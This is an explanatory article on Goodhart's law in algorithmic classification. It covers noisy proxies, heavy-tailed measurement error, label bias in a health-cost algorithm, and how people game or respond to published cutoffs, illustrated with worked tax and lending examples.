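# Goodhart's law in algorithmic classification: noisy proxies and populations that respond

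## What a classifier measures and what can change when it is used

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once somebody relies on it to control something. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 about monetary policy, and people have since applied it to school examinations, hospital management and the ranking of scientists. It also applies to algorithmic classification, in which an institution sorts people by a score, as when a bank decides who gets a loan or a tax office decides whose return to examine. The score stands in for something the institution cannot see. People who care about the result have a reason to change their score or their behavior, and the institution may then face a different population from the one it studied when it built the classifier.

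Two branches of computer science deal with this problem. Strategic classification is the study of how to classify people who change their data in response to the rule, and performative prediction covers any prediction whose use changes the data it is later tested on.

### A tax authority with a noisy score

Suppose a tax authority has to decide whom to penalise. Each taxpayer either reports honestly (y = 1) or does not (y = 0). This behaviour is the target. The authority wants to know y and, ideally, to encourage honest reporting, but it cannot observe y. It instead observes a signal s, a number computed from each return. The signal is higher on average for honest taxpayers, but its distributions for the two groups overlap heavily. The authority sets a cutoff τ and penalises only those whose s is below it.

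The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses a similar system. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal-news site, its Discriminant Function System has long scored each return for the likelihood of unreported income or overclaimed deductions, and the agency has since added machine learning. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, the IRS had 126 active AI projects in June 2025, up from 10 reported in August 2022, though 77 of the 126 were still in development. The projects cover audit selection, among other areas. Unlike in the invented authority's system, a high IRS score means a return is suspicious, and the score is used only to select returns for an audit. The invented authority skips the audit and decides the penalty from the score alone.

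The tax authority also has to choose the target. The tax code is complicated, and many wrong returns are honest mistakes by taxpayers or the preparers they pay. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), a study of IRS audit models, puts total noncompliance, deliberate or not, at about $440 billion a year, and says the algorithmic part of audit selection has historically been a classifier that predicts misreporting. If the authority cares about evasion, a "misreported" label is only a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the target, because it also covers honest mistakes. In the invented case, y is a choice, and an honest taxpayer's mistakes are part of the noise in s.

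Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, work an example in which the signal follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 1 for people who comply and on 0 for people who do not. Take that signal, a cutoff of τ = 0, and 1,000 taxpayers of whom 800 are honest. The base rate, meaning the share who comply, is then 80%. Crossing behaviour with decision gives the four cells of the confusion matrix:

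| | Left alone (s ≥ 0) | Penalised (s < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (800) | 673 true positives | 127 false negatives |
| Dishonest (200) | 100 false positives | 100 true negatives |

"Positive" here means the favourable result, as it does for Penn and Patty, so a false positive is a dishonest taxpayer who escapes detection. Fraud investigators usually use "positive" to mean an alarm, so it is easy to misread a paper by assuming the wrong convention.

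The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of honest taxpayers whom the authority leaves alone, 673 out of 800, or 84%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of dishonest taxpayers whom it leaves alone, 50%. Accuracy is the share of all taxpayers it classifies correctly, 773 out of 1,000, or 77.3%. Penalising nobody would give a higher accuracy, 80%.

That comparison holds the 800 honest taxpayers fixed, and they may not stay fixed. Let r be the stakes, the difference to a taxpayer between the favourable result and the penalty, and let c be the cost of honesty, mainly the tax that a dishonest return would have saved. An honest taxpayer gets the favourable result with probability TPR and a dishonest one with probability FPR, so honesty pays when

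c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR).

The right-hand side is the incentive to comply. With stakes of $10,000, it is about $3,400 at the cutoff of 0. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out that only the net difference r matters for behaviour, so a reward for passing and a fine for failing are interchangeable if they add up to the same difference. The base rate is the share of taxpayers whose c falls below the incentive, so it depends on the classifier. If the authority penalises nobody, both rates are 100%, the incentive is zero, and the only taxpayers who remain honest are those who would be honest without an incentive. Unless all 800 honest taxpayers are of that kind, accuracy falls below the expected 80% soon after the authority adopts this policy.

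### Three wordings of the law

In the early 1970s many central banks adopted targets for the money supply as an intermediate step toward controlling inflation. Each tended to pick the monetary aggregate that had so far tracked nominal incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates the banks had chosen. Goodhart gives this account in an encyclopedia entry that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

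Goodhart calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. His modesty seems right, because the oil shock and a property boom and bust had disturbed the same relationships. Also, if a central bank picks the monetary aggregate with the steadiest record, part of that record is probably luck, so the relationship will look worse afterwards even if nobody reacts to the target.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who wrote about the evaluation of social programmes, formulated a similar law independently of Goodhart and, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), before him. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of Campbell's examples was a teaching experiment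 in Texarkana that paid contractors by their pupils' test gains. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, which spoiled the scores as a measure and took up time meant for teaching.

The best-known version came later, when the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote about the inspection of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her "target" is a figure that people have to reach, which is nearly the opposite of the word's usual meaning in classification, the hidden thing a model should infer.

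The three wordings lead to different predictions for the tax authority. Under Goodhart's, the correlation between score and honesty will tend to weaken once penalties depend on the score. Campbell's adds damage to tax compliance itself, as when a trader gives up legitimate deductions because they look suspicious. It also allows for degrees, so higher stakes should cause more trouble. Strathern's omits both the degrees and Goodhart's "tend to", and is too strong as a universal statement. It also equates the loss of a good measure with failure, but the loss need not be a failure. If penalties made every taxpayer honest, the authority would have achieved its aim, even though the score could no longer distinguish honest taxpayers from dishonest ones.

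### Four mechanisms

None of these wordings explains how the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and it distinguishes four mechanisms. In its basic model, a regulator cannot see the goal and accepts every case whose proxy exceeds a threshold, which is the same rule the tax authority uses.

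In the *regressional* form of Goodhart's law, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting on the proxy also selects on noise. In the table above, 127 of the 227 people the authority penalises are honest taxpayers whose returns looked suspicious by chance. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

In *extremal* Goodhart, a relationship learned on ordinary cases fails at the extremes, either because the model was too simple or because a different process operates there. A score that an authority fitted on wage earners may be uninformative for people with income from a dozen partnerships.

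In causal Goodhart, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who uses a model of wind speed to site windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. A tax authority might issue software that corrects arithmetic and fills in missing boxes. Honest and dishonest filers would then both submit tidy returns, so sloppiness, once a possible sign of dishonesty, would no longer help tell them apart.

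In the *adversarial* form of Goodhart's law, other people pursuing their own goals break the relationship between the proxy and its target. For example, tax preparers work out which deductions lower the score and move the money to lines that do not. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish the "cobra effect", in which the regulator's own incentive gives people the reason to act. Most responses to a tax penalty are of this kind.

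The regressional and extremal mechanisms require only selection. They operate even when no taxpayer has heard of the score, so the authority can look for them in data it already holds. The causal and adversarial mechanisms appear only after somebody acts, so old data may not show them.

### What moves after deployment

The typology covers the link between proxy and goal. It leaves out that, when a classifier is used on people, the goal itself can change while the link stays intact. After any deployment, it helps to ask which of three things has changed.

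The features may have changed, for example through gaming, which means changing the signal without changing the target. A dishonest trader might split an invented expense over several lines so that none of them stands out. Goodhart later studied this case with Hennessy in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), which considers models that are trained on clean data but whose inputs people later manipulate at a cost to themselves.

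Alternatively, the behaviour itself may have changed. In improvement, people change the target itself and the signal follows. For example, the trader starts to declare cash sales, and the return looks more honest because it is more honest. Behaviour can also get worse if the rule makes honesty less worthwhile. Penn (2025), in *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, calls the response of features "data performativity" and the response of behaviour "outcome performativity", and notes that most research has dealt with features and taken behaviour as given.

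The choice between these responses depends on their relative cost. Penn and Patty model gaming as a third action, which they call cheating. It improves the signal and costs a fraction of what compliance costs, but still counts as noncompliance. Cheating provides part of the advantage that compliance does, and nobody cheats if its share of the cost is at least as large as its share of the advantage. Suppose a gamed return passes 70% of the time, against 84% for an honest one and 50% for a plainly dishonest one. Gaming then provides 20 of the 34 points, or 59%, so it attracts no one if it costs at least 59% of what honesty costs. The authority can therefore reduce gaming by making it more expensive or less effective, or by making honesty cheaper.

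Accuracy alone does not show which of the two responses has occurred. If half of the 200 dishonest taxpayers in the example of 1,000 game the score, the number who go undetected rises from 100 to 120, and accuracy falls from 77.3% to 75.3%. Accuracy falls by the same amount if nobody games the score but 59 of the honest taxpayers become dishonest. An authority that watched only accuracy would not know whether to repair its score or its incentives. If 100 of the dishonest taxpayers became honest instead, accuracy would rise from 77.3% to 80.7%, even though the score would be no better at distinguishing honest taxpayers from dishonest ones.

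The outcome can also change without any choice by the taxpayer, because the institution acts on its prediction. Suppose the authority freezes the refunds of traders with low scores. Some of them run short of cash and miss their next tax payment, so in next year's data, low scores will predict missed payments. A lender who charges risky borrowers more can cause defaults in the same way. This case is closest to the windmills, because nobody gamed the score and making it harder to fake would not help. The authority would have to measure the freeze's effect, for instance by comparing similar traders whose refunds it did and did not freeze.

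### Two timings

How the designer should allow for all this depends on the order of moves. The designer may commit to a rule in advance. In Penn's account, each person privately knows their own cost of complying, while the designer knows how costs and signals are distributed. The designer announces a rule, people choose their behaviour in response, signals arrive, and the designer applies the rule as announced. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The designer chooses the rule based on how the population will behave under it, and keeps to it even if the resulting data would favour another.

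Alternatively, the authority can refit its rule each year to the latest data, which reflect how taxpayers responded to the previous rule. If this process settles, the result is a stable model, one that best fits the data its own use generates. Penn and Patty distinguish this model from the rule that a committed designer would choose.

In the tax example, with 800 honest taxpayers in 1,000, the most accurate cutoff is about −0.89, the score at which a taxpayer is as likely to be honest as not. Lowering the cutoff from 0 to that score would raise accuracy on last year's data from 77.3% to 81.4%, so an authority that refits will lower it. But the lower cutoff lets more than four-fifths of dishonest taxpayers through, and the incentive to comply drops from about $3,400 to about $1,600. Everyone whose cost of honesty lies between those two figures then has a reason to cheat. The following year's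 data will contain more dishonest returns, and the most accurate cutoff will rise again.

A committed authority could have held the cutoff at 0 and accepted the lower figure because the 80% base rate depended on that cutoff. To do this, it would need to know roughly how the costs of honesty are distributed across the population, which tax returns don't record. Refitting requires only the returns and some later check on who was honest. The authority would also have to defend a cutoff every year that its own analysts could show to be less accurate than another.

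## Checking the proxy before anyone responds to it

The authority starts with a score, some old data and a population that has not yet reacted, whether it commits to a rule or refits the rule every year. The score can already be misleading, either because selection picks up noise or because the authority trained its model to predict the wrong thing.

### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose the authority wants to exempt its most reliable businesses from routine checks. The target is true reliability, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score equals reliability plus independent noise with the same distribution. The authority exempts businesses with the top 1% of scores, so the cutoff is about 3.29.

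Reliability and noise each have a variance of 1, so the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.414. The top 1% of a normal distribution lies on average 2.665 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the exempt businesses a mean score of 2.665 × 1.414 = 3.77. Because reliability and noise vary equally, each accounts on average for half of a high score, so the mean reliability of the exempt businesses is about 1.88. If the authority scored them again with fresh noise, their mean score would fall to about 1.88.

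Selection is still worthwhile. A random draw would give a mean reliability of 0, and a perfect measure would give 2.67. Stricter selection raises the mean, from 1.24 in the top 10% to 2.38 in the top 0.1%. But the score is a poor guide to differences within the exempt group. Its correlation with reliability is 0.71 across all businesses and about 0.30 in the top 1%. The correlation is weaker there because the scores lie close together, while businesses with the same score still differ in reliability as much as they do elsewhere. This happens even with a useful score, so a weak correlation among those already selected is not evidence that the selection failed.

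### What shrinking the estimate repairs

The standard remedy is to shrink each score toward the mean:

estimate = mean + (variance of target ÷ variance of score) × (score − mean).

Here the ratio is one half, so a score of 4 becomes an estimate of 2. The estimates for the exempt businesses now average 1.88, which corrects the overstatement. The authority still exempts the same businesses, because halving every score preserves the ranking. Any one business's true reliability still varies around its estimate with a standard deviation of 0.71.

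Shrinkage can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) describes a decision maker who chooses from two groups of equal quality without knowing that the estimates are noisier for one of them. Suppose the figures above apply to new businesses, and established ones, with their longer records, have a noise variance of 0.25. At the same cutoff, 1% of new businesses pass but only 0.16% of established ones, although the two groups are equally reliable. Among those that pass, mean reliability is 1.88 for new businesses and 2.89 for established ones. An authority that knew both variances would multiply new businesses' scores by 0.5 and established businesses' scores by 0.8 before ranking them, and established businesses would then fill most of the top places.

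Knowing how noisy each score is may not be enough to correct it, because the noise can be related to the true value. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, studied estimates of how well children from poor families in each US census tract do as adults. Tracts with few such children have noisy estimates, and standard shrinkage moves those estimates the most toward the overall mean. But these tracts also tend to have higher true mobility, so the overall mean is too low for them. For a few measures of mobility, choosing tracts by the shrunk estimates gave worse tracts than choosing by the raw ones, though standard shrinkage did better than the raw estimates for the measure economists had used to choose tracts in Seattle. Chen's method instead shrinks each estimate toward the mean of tracts with similar precision. In simulations, it captured over 90% of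 the possible reduction in squared error, compared with an average of 70% for the standard method.

The usual intervals around shrunk estimates also leave out the error in estimating the shrinkage rule, as *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2026) points out in a reanalysis of 10,056 tracts. This omission matters when an institution has to choose between two close candidates.

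### When large errors are not rare enough

The examples so far used normal noise, in which very large errors almost never occur. Now let one record in 500, at random, contain a data error that adds 10 points to the score. The correlation between score and reliability across all businesses drops only from 0.71 to 0.67. The mean reliability of the exempt businesses can change much more:

| Share exempted | Normal noise only | With rare data errors |
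|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 1.55 |
| Top 0.2% | 2.24 | 0.02 |

An authority that tightens its rule from the top 1% to the top 0.2% exempts almost only businesses with corrupted records. Halving every score wouldn't help, because those businesses would still rank highest. The authority needs a rule that treats a score of 10 as a probable mistake, and it must check some of the top-scoring businesses before it can write one.

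El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work out the general pattern in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. In their model, a measure equals the true goal plus a discrepancy that is independent of the goal, and an institution keeps only the cases with the highest values of the measure. As the institution becomes more selective, the effect on the goal depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly discrepancies become rarer as they get larger.

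If the goal and error are both normal, then as the cutoff rises, the correlation between measure and goal among the selected falls toward zero, but extremely slowly, and the mean goal keeps rising. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more generally that the mean goal rises without limit if the goal has no upper limit, the error is independent of the goal, and the error's tail is thinner than any exponential.

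If the error is exponential and the goal lies between 0 and 1, the mean goal stays constant above a certain cutoff. When an exponential error lifts a case over the cutoff, its expected excess is the same however large the error had to be. Beyond that cutoff, a higher measure therefore gives no further information about the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law, in which further selection is useless but does no harm.

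Under a power law, the chance that an error exceeds some large value falls only by a fixed fraction each time that value doubles. So the larger the error a case needs to pass, the further its error is expected to exceed that minimum. For example, suppose the cutoff is 5 and errors above any level x average 5x/3. A case with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 4, and its expected measure if it passes is 1 + 6.67 = 7.67. A case with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 5, and its expected measure if it passes is 8.33. Among the cases that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher measures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this negative correlation a strong Goodhart's law. In one case they plot, measure and goal correlate almost perfectly across the whole population, but as selection tightens, the mean goal of the selected cases rises and then falls sharply back to the population mean.

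If the error is independent of the goal, selecting on the proxy does no worse on average than selecting at random. But Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error's tail is also sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average goal value of those selected approaches the population average as the cutoff rises. A very strict cutoff then does little better than random selection, and worse than a more moderate one.

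El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rule of thumb for how selective an institution can safely be. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, it should select at least the top 49%, and if the correlation is 0.99, at least the top 14%. This is too strict as a general rule. It does not hold for normally distributed error, and when goal and error both followed power laws, harm appeared in their example only at a selection rate of about one in four million. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the measure becomes more informative at the top, because an extreme measurement then probably reflects an extreme value of the goal.

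The relevant tail is the one the institution acts on. An authority that penalises low scores should worry most about errors that give honest returns very low scores.

### When the error depends on the target

In practice the error is often related to the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. In their normal case, the goal has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c. At a high cutoff m, the mean goal of the selected is approximately

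m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c).

If the goal varies more than the error, a + c is always positive. The mean goal then keeps rising with the cutoff even though its correlation with the measure weakens, an outcome that Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign. If the error varies more, a + c can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point on the cutoff lowers the mean goal by a quarter of a point. A designer could easily detect this case, because the measure and goal would also be negatively correlated in the whole population.

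Heavy tails make dependence more dangerous. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the goal cannot go below zero, the error follows a power law, and large errors tend to accompany low goals. Hard selection then drives the mean goal to zero, which is worse than a lottery would do. The mean falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. A designer therefore cannot judge a score by the tail of its error alone, although this is one constructed example with the harmful link built in and does not show that light tails are dangerous in general. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case in which the mean goal falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

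These papers use "strong" in different senses. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use it for a negative correlation between proxy and goal among the selected, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) follows them, adding that the mean goal falls. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) use it only when the goal goes to its minimum. If the goal is bounded and the error is independent with a power-law distribution, selection ends up no better than random, which is strong by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition but weak by Majka and El-Mhamdi's.

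Thin tails do not protect against every kind of dependence. In the earlier tax example, honest scores were centred on 1, dishonest ones were centred on 0, and 80% of taxpayers were honest. Suppose the dishonest scores have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, because some invented accounts are clumsy and others are tidier than any real business's. A return with a score of 2 is then honest with a probability of 89%, but the probability falls to 40% at a score of 4 and 6% at a score of 5. The highest scores belong mostly to dishonest taxpayers, even though all the noise is normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi's normal case excludes this pattern because its error has the same spread at every level of the goal.

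### The wrong label: health cost and health need

In all these cases the score measured the right quantity imperfectly. A model can also predict the wrong quantity accurately, if nobody recorded the right one and the designer trained it on a proxy label. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients with complex health needs for programmes of extra care. It was trained to predict a patient's total medical cost in the following year, and it did not use race as an input. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, compared its scores with patients' health records.

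The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, so the 46.5% measures the size of the gap and is not a prediction of what a better model would achieve.

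The algorithm predicted its label, cost, well. In the top 5% of predicted risk, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The problem was that the relationship between cost and need differed by race. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers to care and to how the health system treats Black patients, among other causes. Unlike noise, this error does not average out, and a larger dataset would only reproduce it more precisely. Doctors' judgement corrected little of it. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that selected patients at the same scores without regard to race.

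The researchers also trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The table gives results for the top 3% of patients under each model. "Avoidable cost" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
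| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the label it was trained to predict, but none did badly on the others. The makeup of the selected group varied far more, nearly twofold. A designer who compared only predictive performance could have thought the labels were interchangeable.

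The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Later work on the same data found that a wrong label also changes which inputs a model should use. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 predictors, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. Selecting patients with the smaller model enrolled more people who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, at every programme size, and more Black patients. The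 released data are a synthetic version of the originals, so the direction of these differences matters more than their exact size.

Their explanation is clearest for policing, where arrest stands in for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences and, if neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, is less likely to offend again. They are nevertheless more likely to be arrested again. A model that includes neighbourhood therefore predicts arrests better but crime worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove, for models that are linear in the feature, that a designer should leave it out if its correlations with the proxy and the target have opposite signs among people who are alike on the remaining features. If the proxy differs from the target only by independent noise, the usual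 advice to include more information generally holds.

### What a held-out test cannot find

Designers usually test a model on held-out data, which are records kept out of training. This detects a model that has memorised its training set, but not a wrong label. If the inputs partly predict the error in the label, the model with the lowest loss predicts the target plus that part of the error. The held-out labels contain the same error, so reproducing it improves the model's score. In a held-out test that measured the share of costs captured, the cost model in the table above would score higher, with 16.5% against 12.1%.

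*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that such a fault can go unnoticed if ethical review begins only after a team has trained and validated the model. Its further claim that a conventional validity test would have approved cost as a label goes too far, because Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault with an ordinary calibration check that compared the scores with health as well as with cost. A designer needs a second measurement of the target that does not come from the process that produced the label.

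For the tax authority, this could be a thorough examination of a random sample of returns, with extra ones near the cutoff and at the extremes. About 400 returns from one band of scores are enough to estimate the honest share in that band to within five percentage points. The authority can then check whether the honest share keeps rising with the score or levels off and falls, and whether returns with the same score are equally likely to be honest in different groups. If it examined only the returns that the score flags, it would miss the errors at the other end of the scale.

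Some checks need no new measurements. Kwa and colleagues studied models that grade AI outputs, using probability plots and the Hill estimator, which uses the largest observations to estimate how slowly a distribution's tail thins out. A thin-tailed score suggests thin-tailed error. If the score is heavy-tailed, the cause could be the target or the error, and only verified cases from the tail can show which.

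The designer can also ask how each label was produced. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* puts this question at the first stage, before any modelling. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe a stroke model whose best predictors included accidental injury and colonoscopy. Its label was a billing code, which a patient received only after seeing a doctor and having the right tests, so the model had largely learned to predict who uses health care. It is a warning sign when predictors plausibly explain why a case was recorded but not why it occurred. Thomas and Uminsky also recommend using several metrics and involving the people affected, who may know of obstacles that no dataset records.

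If several candidate labels exist, the designer can train a model on each and compare the people each model selects, as in the hospital experiment. This doesn't always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a diagnostic called AEquity on a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. The diagnostic flagged the cost labels as biased but did not flag the label based on active chronic conditions. It can only help choose among labels that somebody has already collected.

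When no one can observe the target, as with undetected crime, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest simulating it under a range of assumptions. They took 25,918 felony arrests and simulated future offences, varying the assumed link between heavily policed areas and crime among people of the same age and arrest record. Leaving out location improved the prediction of offences when the link was negative and worsened it when the link was sufficiently positive. Whether to include location therefore depended on an assumption that the arrest data could not test.

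## Anticipating changes to the features

A score that passes all these checks can still fail once people start gaming it. A designer who can predict how people will change their features can allow for those changes before announcing the rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave this problem its standard form. It opens with the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, which predicts success at school. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

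### Publishing a rule that people will game

In the model, the designer commits to a published rule, using labelled examples from before anyone responded and knowing what it costs people to change their features. Someone whom the rule already accepts does nothing. Anyone else looks for the cheapest change that would get them accepted and, with r again standing for the stakes, makes it if

cost of the change < r.

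Otherwise they stay as they are. This choice is the person's best response. The designer scores the rule by comparing each result with the correct answer for the person's original features. Nothing people do in this model changes y, so every response is gaming.

Suppose that loan applicants are truly qualified if their credit score is 600 or more, and that 1,000 applicants have scores spread evenly from 500 to 700. Raising a score by one point costs $10 and makes nobody more likely to repay. The loan is worth $400, so applicants will move up to 40 points. (Hardt and colleagues assume that people stay put if a move costs exactly what it is worth. Here they move, which keeps the numbers round.)

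If the lender sets the cutoff at 600, everyone who starts at 560 or more gets a loan, including 200 unqualified applicants, and accuracy is 80%. If the lender announces a cutoff of 640 instead, only applicants who start at 600 or more find it worth reaching. The lender then accepts all 500 qualified applicants and nobody else, so accuracy is 100%.

Hardt and colleagues show that this kind of adjustment also works with more than a single score, as long as costs are "separable". In the simplest case, each set of features is assigned a number, and the cost of moving from one set to another is the increase in that number, or zero if it doesn't increase. People who move choose the accepted features with the lowest number, so only that lowest number affects who gets in. The designer can therefore rank all sets of features by their numbers and look for the best cutoff. With enough labelled examples,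 the resulting accuracy comes as close as the designer likes to the best any rule could achieve when people respond this way.

For general costs, even getting close to the best accuracy is NP-hard, whether or not the designer knows everyone's true label. This means that no known method does it in reasonable time for large populations. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no algorithm can always find even a locally optimal rule in polynomial time, unless P and PLS, two classes of problem that complexity theorists believe to be different, are the same.

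Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They made rough estimates of how much each change to a review would burden a spammer. Adding words was a small burden, for instance, while removing the link the spam was meant to promote was a large one. They then simulated spammers whose true burdens differed from these estimates. Their rule was more accurate than a standard linear classifier even when there was only a little gaming. This is good evidence that the designer doesn't need to know the burdens exactly. But the experiment did not test the assumption that spammers respond perfectly to the rule, because the simulated spammers always did.

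### What the qualified pay

At a cutoff of 640, the 200 qualified applicants who start between 600 and 640 must incur a cost to reach the cutoff and get a loan they already deserved. The confusion matrix does not show this cost, because the lender accepts all of them. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) proposes measuring it with the *social burden* of a rule, which is the average, over all qualified people, of the lowest cost at which each could get accepted. For someone who already passes, that cost is zero.

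| Cutoff | Lowest original score accepted | Accuracy | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 560 | 80% | $0 |
| 620 | 580 | 90% | $20 |
| 640 | 600 | 100% | $80 |
| 660 | 620 | 90% | $180 |

The first ten points of accuracy cost each qualified applicant $20 on average, and the next ten cost another $60. Total spending on gaming is $40,000 at each of these cutoffs, but unqualified applicants pay all of it at 600 and qualified applicants pay all of it at 640. In this example, a higher cutoff changes who has to do the gaming without reducing it.

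Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds whenever features that indicate a higher chance of being qualified take more effort to reach, and moving to worse features takes none. Any cutoff that is more accurate than the unadjusted one then also imposes a higher burden. Beyond the most accurate cutoff, accuracy falls while the burden keeps rising, so the designer in this example should choose a cutoff between 600 and 640. Their own example is an aid organisation after a disaster. The people who qualify are those in need, who are least able to prove it, but false claims use up aid that others need, so a cutoff somewhere in the middle is probably best.

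Some cutoffs with a lower burden than the most accurate one also survive refitting. A lender who refits sees a cluster of applicants at exactly the cutoff and must accept or reject them as a group. At a cutoff of 620, the cluster comes from original scores of 580 to 620, and half of it is qualified. At cutoffs from 620 to 640, at least half of the cluster is qualified, so the lender has no reason to change the cutoff, and each of these cutoffs is stable in the model.

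The burden includes the cost of reaching the cutoff even for people who would not pay it. At a cutoff of 660, for example, qualified applicants with scores below 620 give up, but their costs still count toward the $180. Milli and colleagues, who did not believe that people respond as well as the model assumes, chose this definition because it makes sense however people behave. The burden can also differ between groups, and *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) notes that equal true positive rates do not guarantee similar burdens.

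### People who miss the cutoff

If everyone knew the cutoff of 640 and could reach it exactly, the lender's data would show a cluster at 640 and no scores between 600 and 640. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) point out in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that real data often look different. In a set of US credit scores from 2003, when 620 was a common cutoff for prime loans, the distribution is smooth at 620. Yelp restaurant ratings show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that the credit data are weak evidence, since lenders also use other cutoffs and other information.

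Björkegren and colleagues tested the assumption more directly in a field experiment in Kenya, where they rewarded people if an app guessed that they had a high income. Participants who saw the weights in the app's rule tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who did not see them often failed to move in the right direction. Exact responses do happen when somebody controls the score directly. Until about 2012, the number of scores on New York's high-school exit exams jumped at the pass marks because teachers were altering their students' scores. The jumps disappeared after a grading reform.

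The perfect-response model is also fragile. Suppose one applicant in a hundred never changes anything. At a cutoff of 640, the data now include a few applicants with scores from 600 to 640, all qualified but rejected. A lender who refits will lower the cutoff to 600 to accept them. That also lets in everyone else from 560 upwards, so the next refits raise the cutoff a little at a time. When it gets close to 620, a cutoff of 600 again gives the fewest errors on the latest data, and the cycle starts over. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that in a one-dimensional setting like this, no stable cutoff exists if any fixed share of people, however small, ignores the rule and the rest respond perfectly.

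Their alternative is *noisy response*, in which each person misjudges the cutoff by a random amount and makes the best move for the cutoff they perceive. Some therefore stop short and others go further than they need to. The error can represent a misunderstanding of the rule or imperfect control over one's own score, so the model applies even when the rule is public. This randomness removes the sudden jumps in the data, and stable cutoffs exist again.

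Applicants' errors about the cutoff can also reverse the advice to the lender. If these errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 20 points, no more than half of the applicants at any score below the cutoff will reach it, because the rest think it is lower than it is. With a cutoff of 600, the lender approves 61 unqualified applicants and accuracy is 94%. With a cutoff of 640, it rejects 139 qualified applicants and accuracy is 86%. A lender who relied on the perfect-response model would choose 640, losing eight percentage points of accuracy and imposing a burden of $80 per qualified applicant.

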